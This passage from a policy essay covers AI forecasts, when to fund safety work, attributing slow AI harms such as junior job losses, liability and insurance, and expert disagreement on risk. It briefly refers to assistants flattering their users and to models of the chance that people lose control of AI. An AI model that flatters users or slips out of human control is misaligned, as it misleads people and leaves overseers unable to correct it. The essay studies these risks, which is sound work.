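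The forecast usually given as a contrast, around 2050, is for a different event. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked about an AI system on general sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times what people cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047.

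A company could reach the first milestone years before anyone reaches the second, broader one, because the first requires AI that does one job, inside one firm, at whatever price the firm will pay. The 2050 date also leaves out the 20% chance that the broader milestone isn't reached this century. With that chance included, the experts give even odds of reaching it by roughly 2057.

But definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The institute's median expert gave only about a 20% chance that AI would reach the institute's less demanding milestone by 2039.

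The panel answered in April and May 2026. In November METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. This estimate was the largest single reason the AI Futures Project changed its dates. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the project's most aggressive forecast.

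Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

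That is sensible advice for a finance ministry, since these forecasts can shift by years in less time than it takes to pass a budget. Neither milestone marks the start of a slow harm. A laboratory could automate its own research while most clerks still had jobs, and people can come to depend on the AI assistants they already use. The forecasts are more useful for estimating how soon AI systems might change so much that today's safety work no longer applies to them.

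### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave the classic reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early research may tackle the wrong risk, or a problem that someone else would have solved anyway. He thought specific research done immediately could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

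Other work gains from an early start. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes, and so does training, because people use their skills for longer. Recruitment compounds, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have stages that must happen in order, which he called serial depth. He was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

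Serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, is probably more important for slow harms than Ord thought. A survey that follows the same workers for ten years takes ten years, whatever its budget. By contrast, colleges can set up a retraining course for one occupation in a few years, and if they start too soon they may pick the wrong occupation.

Ord at first concluded that most of the risk from AI lay at least 25 years away, relying on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. By March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his median estimate for the arrival of AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He now wants governments to do more to hedge against early arrival, but he also defends slow projects such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much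 effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book would probably not be too late. In July he told Rob Wiblin that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, could easily be more than a decade away.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, arguing that, all else being equal, people should work early, and on risks that might come early. Work done this year helps whether AI arrives soon or late, while work done in ten years helps only if it arrives late. More people will probably be working on the problem by then, so with diminishing returns each extra pound will add less. Funders may therefore be neglecting the case where AI comes soon, even if that case is unlikely.

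The two agree more than they seem to. The nearsightedness Ord describes is one reason all else may not be equal, and it applies much more to specific research than to training or recruitment.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Cook and Corlouer used these considerations to calculate a spending schedule. In their model, funders hold money that earns a return until they spend it on research or on gaining influence, both of which have diminishing returns. A program searches for the schedule that gives the best chance of a good outcome across all the dates when AGI might arrive. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

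Their advice was for philanthropists, whose funds they estimated had grown by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Growth like that is a strong reason to save, but it can stop. One of the main funders they named, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. A government is less likely to lose its savings to bankruptcy than to have the next finance minister spend them on something else.

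### Knowledge that protects later systems

Gan's model of who should supply a developer's safety compute also covers when to use it. In his 18-month scenario, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% throughout lowers the chance that people lose control of AI from 75% to 57.7%. Doing most of the safety work early, at the same cost to customers, lowers it to 51.0%.

A simpler rule does nearly as well. The developer gives safety 25.8% of its compute until AI has covered 30% of the distance to the end point, then returns to 5%, which leaves a risk of 52.1%. Progress is slow at first, so covering that 30% takes about 12 of the 18 months, while three quarters of the danger comes in the last three. The early spending can therefore be spread over about a year and still let the developer learn before the most dangerous period.

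Early work does well because safety knowledge reduces all the danger still ahead, and less remains ahead each month. Meanwhile, customers' compute becomes more valuable, because the developer has more of it in total and its models improve. Safety's share should therefore fall relative to customers' share, unless

growth in safety research's productivity > (this month's danger ÷ danger still ahead) + growth in the value of customers' compute

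In the scenario, the last term is at least 5.5% a month, so the productivity of safety research would have to nearly double every year before late spending could buy more safety. Even if productivity tripled steadily as AI advanced from the start to the end point, early work would still be better.

The result depends on modelling choices that others might not make. Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so a growing stock of compute makes customers' share more valuable but not safety's. If learning rose with the square root of the amount, that advantage would disappear. He also values services equally at all dates. If people cared less about extra services as they grew richer, the advice could reverse. In the main case the danger ends after 18 months, whereas a slow harm would last longer. Gan finds that continuing danger makes early work less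 urgent but does not by itself favour working late.

Knowledge can also go out of date. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a developer should pause capability research for a year and give the freed compute to safety. Starting later is better only if

extra protection later > protection lost in the meantime + added danger during the pause

The added danger arises because people keep using the current model during a pause, and later models are more dangerous. The table gives Gan's results for the same 18-month scenario, with reductions in risk in percentage points from a starting risk of 75%.

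| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, starting in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

In an invented scenario, waiting to spend helps only when research gets more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it gains about three points. Losing half of the early knowledge lowers the result by about fifteen points. Though the scenario is invented, this suggests that funders should worry more about whether a finding will last than about the exact year they pay for it.

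For slow harms, some early spending should keep its value. Records of how displaced clerks fared will still be useful when the AI systems that displaced them are obsolete. A study of how one assistant flatters its users may be worth little after the developer replaces that assistant, unless the study also produces a test that works on the next one.

### Saving money for automated researchers

AI may soon make safety research much cheaper, which would be a new reason to delay spending. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that today's models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan cites this as a reason for optimism, but points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces danger.

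In a simple calculation, saving can look better than spending early. Suppose a harm has a 5% chance of beginning each year, and money is useless once it has begun. The chance that it has not begun after four years is 81%. A pound saved for four years therefore needs to buy only 1.23 times as much safety as a pound spent today to match it on average. If AI halved the cost of safety research by then, the saved pound would buy twice as much, so saving would be clearly better.

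AI agents that do research would help most with failures that have already been defined and measured. They could try many ways of reducing sycophancy, for example, and check each one with a test. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a person has lost confidence in their own judgement after a year with an assistant, and a trial that follows people for a year takes a year even if AI runs it. Money spent now on definitions, baselines and long trials would give cheap agents something to work on later. The prospect of automated research is therefore a reason to pay for measurement sooner and postpone the search for fixes.

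Someone would also have to judge the agents' work. If the agents wrote a thousand proposals and a public body had enough reviewers for only fifty, making proposals ten times cheaper would achieve very little. Training reviewers takes years, so it should be funded early.

A ministry could hold some money back until AI models judged research as well as experts do. Every few months, it could have models choose the better proposal in each of many pairs of safety proposals and compare their choices with the experts'. The test would have to be large, because random guessing on 100 pairs would score between 40% and 60% more than 95% of the time, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence of any skill.

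Holding money back is risky because AI good enough to pass such a test would also speed up capability research. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress takes only about three months, which leaves very little time to spend several years' savings.

### How fast institutions can use money

An institution's *absorptive capacity* is how much it can spend well in a given time. In Gan's model, moving all of a developer's compute into safety multiplies the safety share by 20, but learning by only 2.74:

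0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74

Half of the learning is assumed to need no dedicated compute, and the rest is assumed to rise with the square root of the share of compute dedicated to it. Nobody has measured how quickly returns to safety spending diminish, but some diminishing is hard to avoid.

Suppose a public body's useful output in a year rises with the square root of its budget. If it spends £40 million in one year, it gets half as much done as it would by spending £10 million a year for four years. This counts against both a sudden surge in spending now and saving everything for an emergency.

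Safety work is usually limited more by staff than by compute. Representative Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment for CAISI because nobody could yet say what it would need, and Dutch water authorities have struggled to finish freshwater projects on time. Ord warned that a movement which recruits too fast can lose its original values or fall apart, and a new public agency could have similar trouble. If an agency can raise its useful spending by half each year, it needs about four years to go from £10 million a year to £50 million. A government that waits for clear signs of harm before hiring would spend those four years expanding the agency with the harm already under way.

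### Splitting a budget between two dates

Suppose a ministry has £100 million for a slow harm. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the harm begins in three years, and an 80% chance that it begins in fifteen. Work done now helps in both cases, but money the ministry saves helps only if the harm comes late. Protection rises with the square root of the money behind it, and the harm is equally bad at either date. The ministry should choose the early spending x (in millions) that makes this as large as possible:

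0.2 × √x + 0.8 × √[r × x + k × (100 − x + m)]

Here r is the fraction of early work that is still useful after fifteen years, k is how much a later pound buys compared with a pound today, and m is what future budgets will add if the harm comes late.

| Early work still useful | What a later pound buys | Spend now if future budgets add nothing | Spend now if they add £300m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same | £100m | £100m |
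| Half | The same | £22m | £89m |
| All | Twice as much | £12m | £47m |
| Half | Twice as much | £5m | £21m |

If early work lasts and later money buys no more than early money, saving has no advantage and the ministry should spend everything now. The nearsightedness Ord describes and cheaper automated research both favour saving, which moves the answer down the table. Cotton-Barratt's point about future workers favours spending now, which moves it to the right. Wherever the ministry would otherwise save part of the money, £300 million of later funding quadruples what it should spend now.

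The split depends just as much on the forecast. If the early date is as likely as the late one, the £5 million in the bottom row rises to £53 million, and the £21 million rises to the whole budget. Two ministries that agree about everything else could therefore want very different splits if one believes the AI Futures Project and the other believes the median expert.

The exact split often makes little difference. In the second row, where future budgets add nothing, the best choice is to spend £22 million now. Spending £50 million now gives 98% as much expected protection. Saving everything gives 94%, but it leaves the country with no protection if the harm comes early.

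The ministry's absorptive capacity limits these figures. If it can use only £10 million a year well, it should spend at most £30 million before the early date, even in the four cases where the table gives a higher figure. Some of the £30 million could go to training people who can use the rest.

The example understates one benefit of saving. If a slow harm begins in three years, most of its damage will come after that, and the ministry can use its reserve to retrain people who have already lost work. The reserve will be much less useful for restoring expertise that an institution has already lost, so the ministry should be more willing to save for retraining than for keeping skilled human reviewers in their jobs.

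## Tracing slow harms to AI, and crediting the measures that prevent them

A ministry that has decided when to spend still has to show that AI is causing the harm and that its measures reduce it. A court won't make a developer compensate clerks unless someone can show that AI put them out of work, and the next finance minister can cancel retraining without losing votes if nobody can show that it kept clerks employed. Levies and triggers based on total unemployment avoid some of this difficulty because they apply whatever caused the job losses. But a government that wants to charge particular companies, or find out which measures deserve more money, has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the companies' AI or without the measures.

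### The share of a risk that a cause explains

The *attributable fraction* is the share of a harm's probability that would vanish if a given cause were removed:

attributable fraction = 1 − (risk without the cause ÷ risk with it)

Suppose that 2% of a region's clerks would normally lose their jobs in a year, and that the figure rises to 5% when employers adopt AI. Out of 100,000 clerks, 5,000 lose their jobs, and 3,000 of those would have kept them without AI, though nobody can tell which 3,000. The attributable fraction, or the share of job losses due to AI, is 1 − 2 ÷ 5, which is 60%.

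In many civil cases, claimants must show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. If their only evidence is a rise in risk, the risk must have more than doubled. Each of the 5,000 clerks can show a 60% chance that AI was responsible, so all of them meet this standard. If the risk had risen from 2% to only 3.5%, the chance would be 43% and all 3,500 clerks would fail, although AI caused 1,500 of the job losses.

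The table assumes that each lost job costs a clerk £40,000. It compares the all-or-nothing test with *proportional liability*, under which every claimant receives the attributable fraction of the loss.

| Risk rises from 2% to | Attributable fraction | Loss AI caused | Paid under all-or-nothing test | Paid under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | £120m | £200m | £120m |
| 3.5% | 43% | £60m | nothing | £60m |
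| 2.2% | 9% | £8m | nothing | £8m |

Slow harms often add a little to a risk that many people already face, so the usual test would excuse most of them.

Courts have occasionally divided damages among companies. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard a case brought by women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy. The women could not prove whose pills had harmed them, so the court let them seek damages from the drug's makers in proportion to each company's market share. Other courts have limited this approach.

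A cause that brings harm forward can affect many more people than the fraction implies, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988. A clerk who loses her job in January because of AI, but would have lost it in December anyway, makes no difference to the year's total. Fractions for different causes can also add up to more than 100%. If employers cut jobs only when they have both AI and cheap overseas labour, removing either one would bring the risk back from 5% to 2%. Each cause then has an attributable fraction of 60%, and the fractions alone are not enough to decide how to split the cost.

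### How climate scientists charge damage to companies

Climate science has made the most progress in tracing a gradual harm to particular companies. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, compare the actual world with a simulated one in which one company never emitted anything.

They first run a simple climate model more than 1,000 times, with and without Chevron's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel. These emissions account for about 0.025°C of the just over 1°C of warming by 2020. Next, they use statistical patterns from 80 simulations by larger models to work out how much hotter this made the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they convert the extra heat into lost output, using a formula estimated from past data on heat and income. Hot regions lose more than one percentage point of growth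 for each extra degree on those days, though they recover within two or three years.

By this method, Chevron's emissions caused about $2 trillion of losses between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion. The 111 companies in the study together caused about $28 trillion.

The estimates are much less certain for single events. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, Chevron's estimated contribution ranges from a $1 billion gain to a $7.7 billion loss. This is mildly encouraging for slow harms, since damage added up over decades and across the world may be easier to attribute than damage from a single event. It is less helpful to claimants, who have to prove a particular loss.

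The main criticism is that the calculation counts the damage from fossil fuels but none of the prosperity they brought. Callahan and Mankin concede that they leave this out. They reply that a drug company that fails to warn patients about side effects is liable even if the drug works, and that the worst losses from heat fall on people who have benefited least from fossil fuels.

A less obvious weakness, which matters more for AI, is that the simulation removes Chevron's emissions but assumes other companies' oil sales stay the same. If Chevron had never existed, they would probably have sold much of the same oil. The $2 trillion is therefore an estimate of the damage from Chevron's emissions, which may be far more than the damage the world would have avoided without the company.

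The bill also depends on the year the count starts, which can't be chosen on scientific grounds. A company responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion of heat losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists agreed on the cause of warming.

Better science has not yet made companies pay for climate damage. Only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded by May 2025, and none of those had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). New York City lost a case in 2018 because the judge thought courts should not make climate policy. Vermont has since passed a law to charge polluters directly.

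The method covers only heat, and longer chains of cause and effect are even harder to prove. Catanoso explains in *Study in Nature lays out new pathway to assess climate liability* that a victim of Hurricane Helene, which flooded the Appalachians in 2024, would also have to prove that the heat warmed the Gulf of Mexico, that the storm picked up extra moisture there, and that this moisture worsened the floods.

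### What is missing for AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but the number of jobs lost per million AI conversations depends on how firms use the AI. One firm might use an assistant to take on more customers while another uses the same assistant to cut staff.

Researchers therefore cannot simulate a labour market without AI, and have to compare groups of real people instead. The natural comparison is between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't, but the two differ in other ways. A fast-growing firm may adopt AI early and would have hired more people anyway. AI also affects firms that haven't adopted it, so they don't show what would have happened without AI. They may lose customers to cheaper rivals, or find it easier to recruit because those rivals have stopped hiring. Some may cut junior posts because they expect to adopt AI next year.

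Dividing the blame among developers is even harder, because their products are close substitutes. Suppose five developers together raise the clerks' risk from 2% to 5%. If one of them withdrew, most of its customers would switch to the other four, and the risk might fall only to 4.9%. That developer's attributable fraction is 2%, and five such fractions add up to 10%, although the five developers together account for 60%. A rule based on market share, as in the DES cases, would avoid this gap by making each developer pay its share of the 60%.

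Harm from dependence on AI systems is hard to trace for a different reason. Li and colleagues point out that when someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. A trial that gave a random half of new users a less agreeable assistant could separate these explanations. It would provide better evidence than anyone is likely to get about jobs, but users could cite the results against the developer in court, which gives a company that fears lawsuits a reason not to run the trial.

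### The evidence on young workers

In the best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then divide the ranking into fifths.

From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the sample as a whole grew by about 6%.

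The gap comes from weaker hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not been quitting or losing their jobs faster than others. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. A rise in interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the estimate. The adjustment removes part of AI's effect if graduates are struggling because AI is good at what universities teach, but it is right if they are struggling because the pandemic damaged their education.

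Jobs exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth from before the pandemic to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by late 2022, but not the other 17.

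Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) tests the pattern on government records that link workers to employers. These records cover industries rather than occupations, so Tucker compares industries within states. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but held steady in less exposed industries. Changes in monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately, which is puzzling because few employers could have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks. Some of the trends also seem to have started around the start of the pandemic.

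| Comparison | Shortfall among young workers in exposed work |
|---|---|
| ADP, top two fifths against the rest, to June 2026 | 19% |
| ADP, most against least exposed fifth, to June 2026 | 18 points |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates | 9 points |
| ADP, most against least exposed fifth, 2022 to 2024 | 13 points |
| National survey, same comparison and years | 2 points |
| Government records, by industry, ten quarters | 12% |

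The national survey in the fifth row is the American Community Survey, and the margin of error around its estimate includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than average, and exposed occupations make up more of the sample than of the economy, so the gap may be smaller in the country as a whole.

Studies with other designs have reached conflicting results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use to Danish employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours, even among workers who used chatbots. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) used American online profiles and job advertisements and found that firms adopting AI hired fewer junior staff than other firms did. Both results can be true, because a study of people who already have jobs may miss people who were never hired. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounted for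 much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson's team could not reproduce that result in the ADP data.

Young people's job prospects have probably worsened in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible contributor. That is enough to justify paying for retraining trials and better surveys. It would be a poor basis for billing AI developers, because the amount would double or halve depending on how a court treated graduates' education.

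### Call centres

Call centres should be an easier test, because AI can do much of the work and companies have used it there for years. Global call centre employment is shrinking for the first time in a decade. It has fallen for eight quarters in a row, starting in high-income countries as generative AI spread, according to Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm cited in ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026).

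The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports the industry association's total of 1.68 million workers, up about 4%. In August, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also described overseas call centre employment as growing fast.

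The counts cover different work, because the Philippine total includes other outsourced office jobs as well as call centres. Even so, both could be right if companies are moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones. A call centre worker in Ohio may then have lost her job to someone in Manila rather than to a chatbot, or to someone in Manila whom a chatbot made more productive. But a count by the consultancy Site Selection Group, reported in destinationCRM's *Location Becomes Less Important in Outsourcing Decisions*, contradicts part of this explanation, because it found American contact centre jobs roughly flat.

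AI may have reduced employment in the Philippines below what it would otherwise have been, even though employment there grew. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant let customer support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for beginners. Suppose customers bring 19% more problems. Employers would need 19% more staff without the assistant, but only about 3.5% more with it. Employment would still rise, but it would be 13% lower than without the assistant. However, some of those customers may have come only because AI made the service cheaper, so the loss could be smaller, or there could be none.

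Forecasts made before the change can't reliably replace the missing comparison, because they can be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. The Philippine outsourcing industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, and its best case is now 2.14 million. Blaming AI for all 360,000 missing jobs would assume that the industry would otherwise have met its target. The Straits Times argues that the target was partly too ambitious. American proposals to bring call centre work home may also be discouraging investment in the Philippines.

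### Suing over harm that arrives late

Most displaced clerks would not win compensation in court, even with perfect evidence that AI caused their job loss. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs, mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property. It rarely compensates people for losing work to a competitor or machine that does it more cheaply, since such competition is lawful. Making developers pay for lost work would therefore usually require a tax or a new statute.

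Harm from dependence on AI systems is more likely to be traceable. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Garcia could point to a death and a record of his chatbot conversations, but someone who has gradually lost confidence in their own judgement has no such event to show a court.

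The European Union has made such claims somewhat easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Developers therefore gain less by not investigating. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but not lost work or lost political influence.

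The company responsible for a slow harm may be gone by the time anyone traces the harm to it. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from workers who had breathed its fibres decades earlier. The trust that took over its debts was paying only 5% of each claim's value by 2001.

Delay also weakens a developer's reason to be careful now. Suppose a company expects today's product to lead to a £1 billion bill in 30 years. If the company has a 5% chance of failing in any year, it has only about a 21% chance of still existing to pay. If it also discounts future costs at 10% a year, the bill counts as about £12 million today.

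Very large harms have the same effect even when they aren't delayed. A company worth £10 billion that runs a 1% risk of doing £100 billion of damage imposes an expected loss of £1 billion on others, but can expect to pay only £100 million. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, since the insurer can pay when the company can't and has a reason to demand precautions. But insurers have become less willing to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A fault in a widely used model might produce thousands of claims at once,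 which insurers can absorb less easily than one large claim.

Slow harms are also hard to assign to insurance policies that cover a particular year. American courts spent years deciding whether to make insurers pay for asbestos workers' illnesses based on who provided coverage at exposure, at diagnosis or in between.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some AI disasters would be too large for any developer or insurer to cover, so the threat of a later lawsuit cannot deter them. Weil would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss) when the same danger causes a smaller accident they can afford.

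Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of a related $50 million accident. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion. To make the developer bear that expected loss, a court would have to add $10 billion to the award for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 10% chance of happening.

Weil acknowledges that this would change the law, since courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The size of the awards is another obstacle. The punitive damages in the example are 200 times the actual loss, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the loss would be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance with little evidence. An award of $10 billion could bankrupt a smaller developer, so Weil would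 also require insurance.

Punitive damages can address slow harms only where some victims can sue, and nobody can sue over a country's gradual loss of influence over its own institutions. In principle, a case like Garcia's might let a court charge a developer for damage to other users who could never prove their own losses, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that punitive damages may not punish a company for harming people outside the case.

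Cristian Trout (2024) proposes copying the rules for nuclear power instead. Developers would be liable for a disaster whether or not they were careless, but only up to a limit. They would have to carry insurance up to that limit, so that victims could claim from someone able to pay. But his scheme applies to identifiable disasters, so it would not cover slow harms, which never produce one.

### Who gets credit for prevention

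Credit for a safety measure depends on the same comparison, with the measure in place of the cause:

share of harm prevented = 1 − (risk with the measure ÷ risk without it)

If 5% of clerks would have left the workforce without retraining and only 2% leave with it, retraining has prevented 60% of the harm. But the public sees only the 2%. It can't easily tell a minister who prevented the harm from one who wasted money on a problem that was never going to be serious, because both could say the figure would have been 5%.

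A safeguard that works can remove the evidence that it was needed. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a harm is real, and they buy a safeguard that would stop it completely. They will see no harm whether or not the threat was real, so after ten years they should still put the chance at 40%.

Voters seem to give little credit for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

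The $15 estimate depends on how well they separated the effect of the spending from differences between counties and from luck with the weather. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences used engineering models to estimate that federal mitigation grants save $6 for each dollar spent. Either estimate would make preparedness a better use of money than most relief.

Later research supports the finding about relief. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters punish presidents who turn down a governor's request for disaster aid. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) found that Germany's response to the 2002 Elbe floods raised the governing party's vote by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009. Voters' gratitude lasts longer than critics had assumed, but not long enough to reward a measure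 that takes 20 years to show results.

Researchers disagree more about the reason. Healy and Malhotra blame short-sightedness. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) showed in a formal model that even rational voters may fail to reward prevention, because they cannot easily tell whether a politician is spending money to protect them or for the politician's own benefit. By contrast, everyone can see that relief is needed after a flood. If Gailmard and Patty are right, better evidence could win more support for prevention, whereas short-sighted voters might ignore it.

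On either account, a government facing slow AI harms will be tempted to neglect labour surveys and skilled reviewers, and to wait and pay unemployment benefits instead, because people notice only the benefits. Similarly, a developer that makes its assistant less flattering may lose users at once, while the people it protects won't know they were protected.

Some preventive measures produce a visible record. Operators have closed the Thames Barrier more than 200 times since 1982, and Londoners can see from each closure that the gates held back a high tide. A benefits office could likewise publish how many wrongful AI decisions its reviewers overturned each month, and how much money claimants would otherwise have lost.

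A ministry that offers retraining in some towns before others could choose the first towns by lottery and publish its forecast for both groups before the courses begin. If 5% of clerks then left the workforce in the towns still waiting, but only 3% did in the towns with courses, the ministry could credit the programme with preventing about 40% of the harm. It would need enough towns to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

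## Setting a budget when experts disagree about the size of the hazard

Offering retraining to towns chosen by lottery can show whether it keeps clerks in work, but not how severe job losses will become nationwide. A finance ministry has to set a budget before anyone knows that, so it asks experts. Their answers about AI differ so much that the ministry could use them to justify spending almost nothing or a great deal.

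### How far apart the experts are

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert estimated severity only for risks within their expertise.

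The highest severity level was "catastrophic", which meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts estimated the chance of such an outcome by late 2030, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

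| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practice stays the same (95% interval) | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |

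The intervals overlap so much that the order of the risks means little. They also reflect only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts differed more widely. When each expert had to name three top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Picking at random would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The panel agreed more about who should act, rating general-purpose AI developers and governments highly responsible for most of the risks.

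A ministry can't use these percentages directly in an expected-loss calculation, because "catastrophic" covers both a loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of a year's world output, and a million deaths, which would count as $10 trillion at the American value of about $10 million per life. Lowering the chance of a catastrophic concentration of power from 18% to 11% is therefore worth $7 billion if the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, and $700 billion if it is a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined different policies when asked about practical efforts.

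They also report that the panel's judgements are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That may be close enough for ranking risks, but a tenfold difference can easily change a budget.

To study why such disagreements last, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

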